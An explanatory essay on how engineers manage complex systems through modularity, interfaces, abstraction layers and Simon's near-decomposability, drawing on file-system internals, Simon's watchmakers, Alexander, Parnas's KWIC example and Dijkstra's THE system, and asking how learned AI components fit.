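# Modularity, abstraction layers and near-decomposability: how engineers manage systems too complex for anyone to grasp, and what learned AI components change

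## What are modules, interfaces and abstraction layers?

Modularity is the practice of dividing a system into parts that people can build, understand and replace largely separately. Engineers use it to make things that no single person understands. A laptop combines an operating system, dozens of applications, a disk with its own small computer and billions of transistors. Most of the people who wrote its word processor could not explain how the disk works. The laptop works anyway, because each team needs only a short description of what the neighbouring parts do.

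Spinellis's *Book Review* of Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook on computer systems lists the book's four techniques for coping with complexity: modularity, abstraction, layering and hierarchy. These words overlap in everyday use, and an example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a person has written a letter in a word processor and clicks "Save".

### From the Save button to the transistor

A person saving a letter needs to know only what it says, what to name it and which folder it belongs in, but the application does far more than the click suggests. In *A File Is Not a File* (2012), Harter, Dragga and colleagues recorded what Apple's word processor Pages did while a script created a blank document, inserted 15 photographs and saved the result in Microsoft's .doc format. Pages touched 385 files using eleven threads, which are streams of instructions that run side by side. Among the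 files were 118 images and other media, 25 files of menu labels and similar text in the user's language, and 218 small stores of preferences and other settings. The saved document, which the user sees as a single icon, was itself a miniature file system, with its own directory and a table of where each piece was stored.

The programmers of a word processor, in turn, work with a very simple picture of everything below them. Their code converts the letter into a row of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) and hands it to the operating system, the program that manages the hardware for all the others, through a few system calls that open a file, write the bytes and close the file. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) describes a file at this level as a sequence of bytes that a program can read, write or change in length. This description leaves out how the system allocates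 space, caches data and recovers from crashes. The programmers must know the file's name and the order of its bytes, but not where the bytes go or what sort of disk receives them.

*Evaluation of Baseline Methods for IDD-based SSD External Memory Search* (Suzuki and Fukunaga, 2026) describes the rest of the route in Linux, an operating system. The Virtual File System, a component of Linux, directs the request to whichever file system manages the relevant part of the disk. Linux copies the bytes into the page cache, an area of ordinary memory, and later sends them towards the disk.

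The disk hardware provides only numbered blocks, commonly of 4 kilobytes each, and the file system organises them into files. It keeps a map of free blocks and, for every file, a record called the inode, which holds the file's size, its owner and the location of its contents. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020), in the textbook chapter *File System Implementation*, count the disk operations of a simple file system that keeps nothing in memory. Creating a file inside one folder takes ten. Each new block of contents takes five more: reading the map of free blocks, writing it back with the new block marked as taken, reading the inode, writing it back with the new address, and writing the data. Saving a new letter that fills three blocks therefore takes 25 operations, only three of which write its text. Most real file systems hold writes in memory for five to thirty seconds to combine some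 of these steps, so a crash in that interval loses the changes.

Each layer translates a request into different terms before passing it down. In the lecture *The Block I/O Layer*, Li (2025) gives the example of a person who wants to read slide 20 of a presentation. The application turns this into byte 20,000 of a named file, and the file system turns the byte into block 6,543 of one section of the disk. The block layer, which queues and merges requests from all file systems, turns the block into a sector number for the driver, a program that operates one type of device. Each translation loses some information. *A Survey on the Integration of NAND Flash Storage* (2023) describes a resulting "semantic gap", in which a file system may group related data but cannot pass that grouping through an interface that carries only block numbers.

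If the disk is a solid-state drive, the command arrives at a controller inside the drive. The file system treats the drive as a row of blocks that it can overwrite at will, but a flash chip can write to a page of a few kilobytes only after erasing the whole surrounding region of 128 or 256 kilobytes, as the same textbook explains in *Flash-based SSDs* (2020). Erasing also wears the region out, and manufacturers rate one common type of flash for 10,000 cycles. To overwrite block 100, the controller therefore leaves the old copy in place, writes the new one to a fresh page and records the new location in a table. It also spreads its writes around the chips so that no region wears out early. Someone who writes a file system can ignore all of this and still store files correctly.

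The bottom layer is the memory cell, a transistor with an extra gate. Insulating oxide surrounds this gate, so electrons trapped in it can stay for years (Kim, 2026). The amount of trapped charge represents the data, with two levels of charge for one bit and four levels for two bits. Charge varies continuously, so even "0" and "1" are simplifications. As a cell ages, stray charge builds up in it until the levels become indistinguishable. The engineer who designs the cell needs to know about oxide and voltage, but not about letters.

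### What the terms mean

The file system in this story is a module, a part that people can build, understand and replace largely on its own. Its interface is the stated set of ways other parts may use it, here a handful of calls such as open, read, write and close. The implementation is everything behind the interface, including the inodes and the map of free blocks. Linux offers many file systems. According to *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (Zheng, Zhang and Dajani, 2025), they differ mainly in how they arrange and reach data on the drive, while their interfaces are largely the same because they follow a common standard, POSIX. Engineers designed Ext4 for spinning disks and F2FS for flash, but the word processor saves to either with the same calls.

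An abstraction describes what a part does but not how. Lampson calls this the most important idea in computing because it makes the part simpler to use and lets the people who maintain it change its code without disturbing anyone. As a rough test, he says the description should be much smaller and clearer than the code. If it isn't, the designer has probably exposed details that should have stayed hidden or described something too small to be worth abstracting. A list of calls is only the start of such a description. A fuller one, called a contract, also states what the part requires from its user and what it guarantees in return.

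Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part forces changes in another. The word processor and the disk are loosely coupled. When manufacturers replaced magnetic platters with flash, a very different technology, programs that save letters kept working. The parts inside the word processor are more tightly coupled. If a programmer adds a new kind of footnote to the code that writes documents, the code that reads them has to change too.

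Loosely coupled modules can still affect one another. Zheng and colleagues describe a failure in Hyperledger Fabric, blockchain software that keeps its records in a database, LevelDB, which relies on a file system. LevelDB's code was missing one call, which would have forced data from memory onto the disk immediately. This was usually harmless, but on a nearly full disk it could leave an essential file incomplete, and Fabric then crashed and failed to restart. Developers gave the bug the highest priority and took five months to resolve it. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called systems like this near-decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within the parts and weak, but not absent, between them.

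Engineers can arrange the parts of a system side by side or in a stack. The file systems Ext4 and F2FS are side by side because neither uses the other, so either can be removed without affecting the other. Much the same is true of a word processor's spelling checker and printing code. A file system and a disk driver form a stack, in which the file system depends on the driver, sends requests down to it and gets results back. An abstraction layer is a level in such a stack that offers simple operations to the level above and hides how the levels below carry them out. Most systems combine the two arrangements, with several modules in each layer. To decide where to divide a system into side-by-side modules, the software engineer David Parnas proposed information hiding, the rule that each module should conceal one design decision that is likely to change.

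In a strict stack, each layer uses only the layer directly beneath it. Engineers relax this rule when speed matters. For example, Linux lets a program open a file in a mode that skips the page cache, as Suzuki and Fukunaga describe. For some kinds of memory, it offers a mode that skips the block layer as well.

Engineers take such shortcuts partly because hiding one layer's workings from another can hurt performance. Some file systems write every change to a new place and must periodically clear out stale copies. The flash controller beneath them does the same job, and neither has any record of the other's work. *A Survey on the Integration of NAND Flash Storage* reports that this duplication hurts performance significantly, and it calls for designing the two together. That would mean moving a boundary that a great many products rely on, and Saltzer and Kaashoek's book, in LibreTexts' *Computer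 System Design Principles*, gives the rule that "It is easier to change a module than to change the modularity."

### Why size alone defeats understanding

Engineers put up with these costs because the alternative is worse, and simple counting explains much of why. Suppose that a system has n parts and that any two of them might affect each other. Each part could interact with n − 1 others. Adding these up over all the parts counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairwise interactions is

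n(n − 1)/2.

Ten parts have 45 such pairs, and a thousand parts have 499,500. An engineer who checked one pair a minute would finish the ten-part system within an hour, but the thousand-part system would take about four years of eight-hour working days. Faults also arise from larger groups, as in the Hyperledger failure, which required a database, a file system and a nearly full disk. A thousand parts form about 166 million groups of three.

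The formula gives an upper limit, and in most systems the great majority of pairs never interact. But an engineer without some assurance about which pairs matter has to consider them all. Modules provide that assurance to the extent that they affect each other only through their interfaces. If engineers sort the thousand parts into 100 modules of ten that interact only in this way, each module has 45 pairs inside it, 4,500 in all, and the modules form 4,950 pairs among themselves. The total is 9,450, about a fiftieth of the original number, and someone working inside one module has to consider only its 45 pairs and the interfaces of neighbouring modules. Arranging the 100 modules in a strict stack, where each interacts only with the ones directly above and below it, would cut the 4,950 pairs between modules to 99. Hierarchy, the last of the four techniques, groups the modules themselves into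 larger modules.

The same formula applies to the people who build a system. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects, Brooks argues that having more people to coordinate makes a project more expensive, since much of the cost lies in communicating and repairing the effects of misunderstandings. His main example is OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s that occupied more than 1,000 people at its peak. He reckoned that even a brilliant team of ten would have needed ten years to build it. He favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills, in which each team of about ten supports one lead programmer, who makes the design decisions for the team's piece. A project of 200 people then has to coordinate only the 20 lead programmers, for which the formula gives 190 pairs instead of 19,900.

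### Neural networks and language models

People wrote the instructions for every program in the document-saving example, including the one in the flash controller. The word processor's programmers never read the controller's code, but somebody could read it and find the lines responsible for a given behaviour. A neural network, by contrast, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer chooses. It consists of simple units in successive rows, and each unit combines the numbers that reach it, using a weight to set how much influence each one has. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. The finished network has no written specification of each step it performs.

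A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process, which can produce a letter, an answer or a computer program. Developers usually train the model further to make its output more useful. Anyone with the file of weights can look at every number in it, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how such models work internally as poorly understood. Engineers also call the rows of a network "layers", but these are not abstraction layers, because nobody has specified what each row should provide to the next.

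Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, are now part of ordinary software. A program sends text to a language model and receives text back through an interface that looks much like any other. Language models also work as agents, using tools such as a file editor to carry out tasks in many steps, including writing and changing the modules around them. Can engineers still use modules, interfaces and layers to manage systems too complex for anyone to grasp when some of the parts are learned?

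## Why are complex systems so often built from nearly independent parts?

Engineers have an obvious reason to want parts that hardly affect one another, but it is less obvious why cells, molecules and economies, which no engineer designed, also have such parts. Simon (1962) offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society.

Simon began by observing that complex systems tend to be hierarchies, meaning that their parts are made of smaller parts, down to some level that the observer treats as elementary. An organism has organs, tissues and cells, and a book has chapters, paragraphs and sentences. He deliberately set aside the everyday sense of a hierarchy as a chain of bosses, so a hierarchy in his sense doesn't need anyone in charge. To find the parts of a society, he proposed charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters.

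### The two watchmakers

Simon told a parable to explain why hierarchies are so common. Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often interrupt them by phone. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, so if he puts down an unfinished one to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together by itself, then joins ten of these into a larger one, and then ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only his work on the current piece, so he prospers, while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

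The size of Hora's advantage takes a little algebra. Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds any one part, and let S(k) be the average number of steps, including wasted ones, that he needs to get k parts together. He must first reach k − 1 parts and then take one more step. With probability p that step fails, and he is back at the beginning with all of S(k) still ahead of him. So

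S(k) = S(k − 1) + 1 + p·S(k).

Starting from S(0) = 0, this gives for n parts

S(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p.

If p is 1%, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps to assemble his 1,000 parts. Hora completes 111 assemblies: 100 made from single parts, ten made from those, and the watch itself. Each takes about 10.6 steps, for a total of about 1,174, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long. The gap grows with the size of the watch. Another 1,000 parts would multiply Tempus's time by about 23,000 but only double Hora's.

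Simon's own estimate was about 4,000. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes for an MIT course on computer systems, Saltzer (1996) traces the error to one of the three ratios that Simon multiplied together. The other two were correct: Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete, and Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each one he completes. For the third, Simon compared the work each man loses in an interruption, about 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, and got 20. But this counts only failed attempts, and nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed. Counting both successes and failures, an average attempt takes Tempus 100 steps and Hora about 9.6. The ratio should therefore be about 10.5, which roughly halves Simon's estimate.

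A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption per 1,000 parts instead of one per 100, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Below about one in 5,000, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps per watch to join subassemblies.

Simon applied the same reasoning to evolution. If simple elements combine at random and unstable combinations soon break up, large structures will form quickly only where smaller stable ones already exist, and nobody has to plan this. He wrote that among the possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." He warned against taking the numerical estimate seriously for biology because its assumptions were unrealistic.

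He also saw the pattern in problem solving, and illustrated it with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. A programmer who can test one module by itself has much the same advantage.

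All of this assumes that stable intermediate forms exist. Hora's method would be useless if no group of ten watch parts could hold together alone. A system can also be stable without having separable parts. In the biologist Stuart Kauffman's models of genetic regulation, genes switch one another on and off until the network as a whole settles into a stable pattern. Such a network might evolve through a series of stable states without ever being easy to separate into parts. The parable is also a weak guide to whether trained neural networks are nearly decomposable, since training adjusts all the weights together.

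Designed systems can work without a hierarchy for a while. Saltzer points out that early file systems kept their files in one flat list, and that the World Wide Web began with no hierarchy at all. He reads Simon's thesis as a claim about which systems survive as they grow more complex, not as advice to start with a hierarchy. Some hierarchies also exist for reasons unrelated to interrupted assembly. The computer name ginger.lcs.mit.edu has several levels so that whoever controls one level can let someone else choose the names below it. The person who chose "ginger" had to avoid only the other names in one laboratory, not the names of hundreds of millions of computers across the internet.

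### Heat in a building

The parable describes how a watch is assembled, but not how strongly the finished subassemblies act on one another. Simon illustrated such interactions with a building. Its outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

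Simon defined near-decomposability using a matrix, or table of numbers, for this building. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. The entries outside the blocks are no larger than a small number, ε. If ε were zero, the system would be fully decomposable, and one could study each room on its own.

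In 1961 Simon and the economist Albert Ando had published a proof that systems with such a matrix behave as the building does. To put the result in symbols, let x be the list of all the temperatures and write

dx/dt = (A + εB)x,

where A holds the flows within rooms and εB the much weaker flows between them. When ε is small enough, x changes at first almost as it would under A alone, so each room approaches its own equilibrium nearly independently of the rest. Afterwards the pattern inside each room stays nearly fixed while the room averages, y, slowly change according to a smaller system,

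dy/dt ≈ εMy,

where M describes how whole rooms exchange heat. This system has one equation per room instead of one per cubicle.

Two rooms with two cells each are enough to show the effect. Suppose that heat flows between the two cells of a room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between each cell and its counterpart in the other room at a rate of 0.01. If a₁ and a₂ are the temperatures in room A and b₁ and b₂ those in room B, then

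da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁),

and the other three cells have equations of the same form. Solving the four equations together gives four patterns of temperature, each with its own rate of decay:

| Pattern | Decay rate |
|---|---|
| The average of the whole building | 0 |
| The difference between the two rooms' averages | 0.02 |
| Differences within rooms, with the warmer cells opposite each other | 2 |
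| Differences within rooms, with each warmer cell opposite a cooler one | 2.02 |

A pattern with decay rate r shrinks to e^(−rt) of its original size after time t. The rooms therefore even out internally about 100 times faster than they do with each other.

Suppose room A starts with its two cells at 40 and 20 degrees, and room B with both cells at 10. After three units of time, the cells in room A differ by only 0.05 degrees, while the average temperatures of the two rooms still differ by 18.8, down from 20. The difference between the averages takes about 300 units to shrink to 0.05. The rooms are almost independent in the short run, in the sense that you could ignore room B when predicting the difference between room A's cells and never be off by more than 0.04 degrees.

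In the long run the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures. If room B had started with cells at 15 and 5 degrees instead of 10 and 10, room A's average would have followed exactly the same course. Once the rooms have settled internally, one thermometer in each is enough to follow the whole building. A module's interface summarizes the module in much the same way.

The idea has also spread to biology. *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (Callebaut, 2007) connects near-decomposability with a theory of how organisms develop. The theory predicts that organisms will have units that can change independently.

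### When weak links matter

Weak links can still determine where a system ends up. Room A started at an average of 30 degrees and would have stayed there behind a perfectly insulating wall, but with a coupling of only 0.01 it ends at 20. This is consistent with the theorem, under which the parts are independent only in the short run. Testing a part for an afternoon therefore tells an engineer little about an influence that takes months to build up.

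Heat is also an easy case, because differences in temperature shrink. Suppose instead that a disturbance doubles every hour and that one hundredth of it leaks into a neighbouring part, where it also doubles every hour. The leak reaches the disturbance's original size in less than seven hours. Saltzer says that the weather is a complex system without a real hierarchy, and that meteorologists model it hierarchically only to make the model tractable.

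Thresholds cause similar trouble, as in the Hyperledger failure, which happened only when a disk was nearly full. In his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, the philosopher Paul Cilliers accepts that hierarchy is essential to complex systems but thinks Simon is too optimistic about the connections that cut across it. These connections are nonlinear, meaning their effects are not proportional to their causes, so nobody can assume in general that the effects will stay small. He suggests thinking of complex systems as decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

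Simon had already met a version of this objection in the work of W. M. Elsasser, who held that the detailed structure of protein molecules would in time influence a living cell at every level. Simon answered that biologists could separate the structural features that govern slow development from those that govern the cell's fast chemistry. This is a good answer where the slow influences run through a few identifiable channels, as they do with DNA, but it is less helpful when we don't yet know which of many weak links will matter.

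### The observer's part

Simon acknowledged that "vanishingly few" of all imaginable systems would be nearly decomposable, but he found the property almost everywhere he looked. Either something makes such systems common, or people are bad at noticing systems that lack it.

Simon took the second possibility seriously. People who draw a face usually begin with the outline, then add the eyes and nose, and only then the pupils and lashes. He thought that people also remember things as a kind of topical outline, which has no place for relations between details of different parts. Complex systems without a hierarchy might therefore "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that aren't. The evolutionary argument persuaded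 him that the first explanation was "at least half the truth", though perhaps not all of it.

Simon's best evidence that nearly independent parts are not just a trick of perception comes from chemistry, where the strength of the links can be measured. A typical covalent bond, which holds atoms together in a molecule, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break. A hydrogen bond, which can hold one molecule to another, takes about 10. Simon attributed this difference to the limited number of strong bonds an atom can form. Atoms use these up in making molecules, so only weaker forces are left to act between molecules. Similarly, positive and negative charges mostly cancel out within small bodies, so gravity, a far weaker force, dominates among planets and stars.

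The case is less clear for societies and economies. Simon argued that the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and on broad averages, but he had to make an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most industries. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real systems often do not fall into Simon's blocks. Yang therefore sorts the links by order of magnitude and looks for groups at each level of strength. The cut-offs between levels depend on knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem requires, so two analysts with different problems could divide the same system differently.

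The origin of Simon's 1962 paper is another reason to ask what he was inclined to see. In *Simon on Hierarchy*, Foss (2006) reports the information scholar Philip Agre's argument that the paper arose as a critique of general systems theory, a movement that looked for principles common to physical, biological and social systems. Agre says the movement tried to put self-organisation, or order that arises without direction, above any principle of hierarchy. Foss was "somewhat disturbed" by Simon's habit of ranking hierarchy and organisation above markets.

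Simon opens the paper by doubting that such different systems could have anything important in common, which supports part of this account. But he doesn't treat hierarchy and self-organisation as opposites. In his argument, complex forms can arise by purely random processes, and his example of prices is a hierarchy that nobody directs. Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to the paper for a collection of foundational works, presents it as a contribution to the study of self-organisation and thinks that the similarities Simon found go well beyond metaphor. Cilliers recalls that researchers who first applied complexity theory to organisations rejected hierarchy in favour of "flat systems", and later found that they had neglected structure. Agre's history may explain Simon's choice of examples and emphasis, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and finding out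 whether a given system meets the theorem's conditions requires measurement.

### Parts that overlap

Even a system with strong clusters may not divide cleanly, because one element can belong to several clusters. The architect Christopher Alexander made this objection three years after Simon's lecture, though he was criticizing town planning, not Simon. In *A City is Not a Tree*, he calls a collection of groups a tree if any two of them are either completely separate or nested. In a semilattice, groups may also overlap, provided that the overlap is itself one of the groups.

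His example is a street corner in Berkeley with a traffic light and a drugstore that has a newspaper rack in its entrance. People waiting for the light to change read the headlines, and some buy a paper. The rack therefore works as part of two systems, one with the drugstore and another with the light and the pavement. A planner who assigned it to only one would miss how it sells newspapers.

Alexander thought planned towns failed for this reason on a large scale. In Middlesbrough, an English city of 200,000 people, the planner Ruth Glass proposed 29 separate neighbourhoods. She then checked which areas a neighbourhood's schools, clubs, post offices and grocers served, and found that these areas matched neither the neighbourhood nor one another. The 1943 plan for London likewise treated the city as a set of distinct communities, although hundreds of thousands of people lived in one and worked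 in another.

By Alexander's count, a tree of 20 elements can have at most 19 groups of two or more, while a semilattice can have over a million. He used this comparison to show how much complexity planners throw away, but they do so because nobody could check a million groups. Alexander, like Simon, also suspected that the mind prefers trees. A person asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball may group them as fruits and balls, or as small and large objects. Alexander thought that nobody could picture both groupings at once.

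A strict tree allows no direct link between a piece of one group and a piece of another, but Simon's near-decomposability allows many such links as long as they are weak. The newspaper rack fits this description if sales are few. London's commuters are a harder case, because a job is a strong tie that crosses the boundary every working day. Simon also expected a chart of who talks to whom to show well-defined clusters, whereas Alexander held that in a modern society a person's friends mostly don't know one another. Neither offered a survey, and the pattern could well differ between a village and a capital city.

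Alexander's alternative, the semilattice, also has problems. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, agree that a tree is too simple but show that an ordinary grid of streets already breaks the rules of a semilattice. They also object that Alexander is inconsistent about what his groups contain, which is traffic lights and newsstands in one example and whole settlements in another. They doubt that any general structure of this kind will describe a city adequately. Alexander himself admitted that he could not yet draw a plan for a city with the right overlaps, and that overlap by itself could produce chaos.

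Engineers face the same difficulty whenever two sensible ways of dividing a system don't line up. Saltzer gives the example of a book, which is divided physically into volumes, pages and lines and logically into chapters, sections and paragraphs. Publishers keep the two hierarchies roughly aligned, for instance by starting each chapter on a new page. If every page held one paragraph from each chapter, a single torn page could make the whole book useless. Designers often have far more than two hierarchies to reconcile, and Saltzer warns that it can be very hard to find the correct one among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones.

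## Where should a system be divided?

Given Saltzer's warning, designers need a way to tell a good division from a bad one. Parnas began to find one at Philips, the Dutch electronics firm, where he went on leave from his university in 1969. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes a lunch there at which Jan, who was writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), asked the database expert Johan what it meant to "open" a file. Johan drew a control block (a small record) on a napkin, with the meaning and address of each field. Jan's team put the napkin in a binder and wrote the compiler to match. Months later Johan's side changed the control block, but nobody updated the napkin. The compiler and the database then failed to work together, and every later change to the control block required changes to both.

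Philips had already divided this work between two teams, but the boundary failed because a detail that was likely to change had crossed it. Parnas's 1971 report, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, observes that the large systems people most often cited as troubled were highly modular. Although everyone recommended dividing systems into modules, hardly anyone explained where to divide them.

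### An index of shifted lines

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) answers this question using the example of a small program that makes a KWIC ("key word in context") index, in which a reader can look up a title by any of its words. The program takes a list of lines and makes every circular shift of each one by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Given the lines "cold river" and "old stone bridge", it prints "bridge old stone", "cold river", "old stone bridge", "river cold" and "stone bridge old". A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas asked his readers to treat it as a large project.

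The design that most programmers would propose follows a flowchart, with one module for each step and another to run them in order:

- **Input** reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each unit of memory. It also makes a table of where each line starts.
- **Circular Shift** makes a table with one entry per shift, giving the number of the original line and the address where the shift begins.
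- **Alphabetizing** reads the stored lines and the table of shifts, and makes a new table with the same entries in alphabetical order.
- **Output** prints the index from the sorted table and the stored lines.
- **Master Control** runs the other four in sequence.

Parnas's alternative, the information-hiding design, has six modules:

- **Line Storage** holds the lines. Other modules get at them only by calling its functions, such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r.
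- **Input** reads the lines and calls Line Storage to store them.
- **Circular Shifter** offers similar functions for the shifts, as if it were a second store that held all of them. CSCHAR(s, w, c) returns character c of word w in shift s.
- **Alphabetizer** offers a function ITH(i), which returns the number of the shift that comes ith in alphabetical order.
- **Output** prints the index.
- **Master Control** does much the same job as before.

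In the example, the two shifts of "cold river" are numbers 1 and 2, and the three shifts of "old stone bridge" are numbers 3 to 5. ITH(1) returns 5, because "bridge old stone" comes first alphabetically, and CSCHAR(5, 1, 1) returns "b". The programmer who writes Output needs only these functions. Output's code is the same whether Circular Shifter stores shift 5 in memory or works out each letter when CSCHAR is called.

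Parnas then listed five decisions that someone might well want to change later. For example, a small index might not need packed characters, and a very large one might not fit in memory.

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the flowchart design | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All five | Line Storage |
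| Packing characters four to a unit | All five | Line Storage |
| Making a table of shifts instead of writing them out | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

Making all five changes would take 16 module edits in the flowchart design and five in the other. Parnas's count of all five modules for some changes may be a little high, since Master Control does little except run the others. The comparison also depends on which changes he chose, and the two designs would do equally well if only the input format ever changed.

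Teams working from the flowchart would also have to agree on the layout of every shared table before they could start, and this layout largely determines how fast the program runs. Teams using the information-hiding design would have to agree only on the functions' names, inputs and outputs. Parnas also thought his design could be understood one module at a time, though he called this a subjective judgment.

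### Why the steps of processing are a poor guide

Parnas's rule is to begin by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to give each one a module that hides it from the other modules. He thought it "almost always incorrect" to begin with a flowchart. A decision such as how to store the lines of text matters at every step in the flowchart, even though the steps happen at different times. If each step becomes a module, programmers working on different modules therefore tend to need to know about the same decision. Parnas accepted that flowcharts had worked for programs of up to 5,000 or 10,000 instructions.

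Parnas's other example was a translator for a simple language whose programs are lists of rules for replacing pieces of text. Such a translator can be an interpreter, which carries out the rules directly, or a compiler, which first turns them into machine code. The two work in a different order, so programmers conventionally divided them into different modules. Parnas's team instead used modules that hid how the translator stored the rules, chose the next one and held the text. This division worked for both kinds of translator, and the main difference was in the module that interprets a rule.

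The two versions of the index could use the same algorithms and data formats, and could even end up as identical machine code. They would differ only for the people who had to write, understand and change them. Parnas was concerned with coupling in the sense of how far a programmer's change spreads, whereas the matrix for Simon's building measures how strongly the parts act on each other while the system runs. By Simon's measure, the flowchart design might look better, because its modules hand over control only a few times, while almost everything in the information-hiding design involves a call to Line Storage.

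Parnas tested the idea on a class of students. He divided a project into five modules and assigned each to a group of four, with each student writing the group's module by a different method. Any version of a module was supposed to work with any version of the others, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. Parnas picked 25 at random, and all of them "eventually" ran, which suggests some needed repairs first. The project was also small. Still, the students couldn't do what Jan and Johan had done, because each module had four different sets of internal details and nobody knew which combinations Parnas would test. They had to rely on a written description of each interface, an early form of contract.

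### Levels are not modules

Parnas's model of a beautiful design was an operating system built at the Technological University in Eindhoven. Dijkstra (1968), in *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system*, describes how six people working half-time made it for a Dutch computer, the EL X8. It ran several users' programs at once by switching among them, and Dijkstra's team arranged it in levels. Each of the four lowest did one job and spared everything above it from dealing with some feature of the machine:

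| Level | Job | What the levels above can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sharing out processor time | How many processors there are |
| 1 | Moving data between memory and a magnetic drum | Where the data physically are |
| 2 | Handling the operator's keyboard and printer | That all programs share one console |
| 3 | Buffering input and output | Which physical devices are in use |
| 4 | Users' programs | |

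Dijkstra listed the operator as level 5, "not implemented by us".

The team tested level 0 thoroughly before adding level 1, and continued upwards in the same way. Dijkstra feared errors that depended on timing, because he knew from experience that they could look like occasional machine faults. A clock and the drum both interrupted the processor at unpredictable moments. If one piece of code had handled both, the team would have had to test it against every possible order of interrupts. The clock mattered so little to the level 1 tests that one tester forgot about it. Separate levels let the team deal with one device at a time, much as Simon's thief could with the clicking dials.

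Dijkstra reported only trivial coding errors, about one per 500 instructions, and promised before testing was complete that the finished system would be flawless. His team was small, consisted mostly of mathematicians and rarely faced changed requirements. Software companies told him that his methods might not work outside a university. He replied that larger projects would need such structure even more.

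Parnas insisted that good modules and good levels are independent. In *On a 'Buzzword'*, Parnas (1974) complains that "hierarchical structure" conveys no information until someone names the parts and the relation between them. For levels, the relation is "uses". Program A uses program B if A calls B and A can't be correct unless B works properly. Level 0 consists of the programs that use no others. A program on level i uses at least one on level i − 1 and none on level i or higher. Programs can be assigned levels this way only if the relation has no loops. If the scheduler, which decides what runs next, stores its data in the file system, and the file system can't run without the scheduler, neither can be built and tested before the other.

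Modules come from a different relation, "part of", in which programs belong to modules and small modules to larger ones. Simon's hierarchies are of this kind. Good levels and good modules don't require each other. The flowchart version of the index could have good levels even if every module depended on how the lines were packed. Modules that hide their decisions well could call one another in a loop and still be easy to change internally.

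Hiding design decisions makes a system easier to change, while arranging modules in levels lets engineers test from the bottom up, or remove the top levels and build something else on what remains. Line Storage, for example, could become the basis of a program that answers questions. In a later paper on software that is easy to extend or cut down, Parnas called the design of the "uses" relation the most critical step.

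### A guide to hundreds of modules

A program with six modules is a weak test of a method for systems too big to understand. So in the late 1970s Parnas and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory began to rebuild the flight software of the A-7E attack aircraft. The software read sensors, worked out the aircraft's position and helped the pilot aim weapons, repeating some calculations 25 times a second on a computer with only 32,000 units of memory. In *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, Parnas, Clements and Weiss describe the Navy's existing program as one of the best of its kind, but also as "one big module" in which it was very hard to find the code that a new requirement affected.

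Information hiding can make it hard to find the module that needs changing. Earlier projects had between five and 20 modules, few enough for an engineer to look through them all, but the A-7E needed hundreds. Most engineers would know nothing about the insides of most modules, so they might have to search many documents to find the right one. When the team tried to work without an overview, some responsibilities ended up in two modules and others in none.

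Their solution was a module guide of less than 30 pages, which everyone on the project had to read. It arranges the modules in a tree and describes each by its secret, the decision it hides. The top level has three modules. One hides the hardware, another hides the required behaviour of the software, and the third hides decisions the programmers made themselves, such as the choice of algorithm. If the Navy bought a new sensor for the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, an engineer could start at the hardware-hiding module, take its branch for devices rather than the one for the computer, and find the module for that sensor without reading the rest of the tree.

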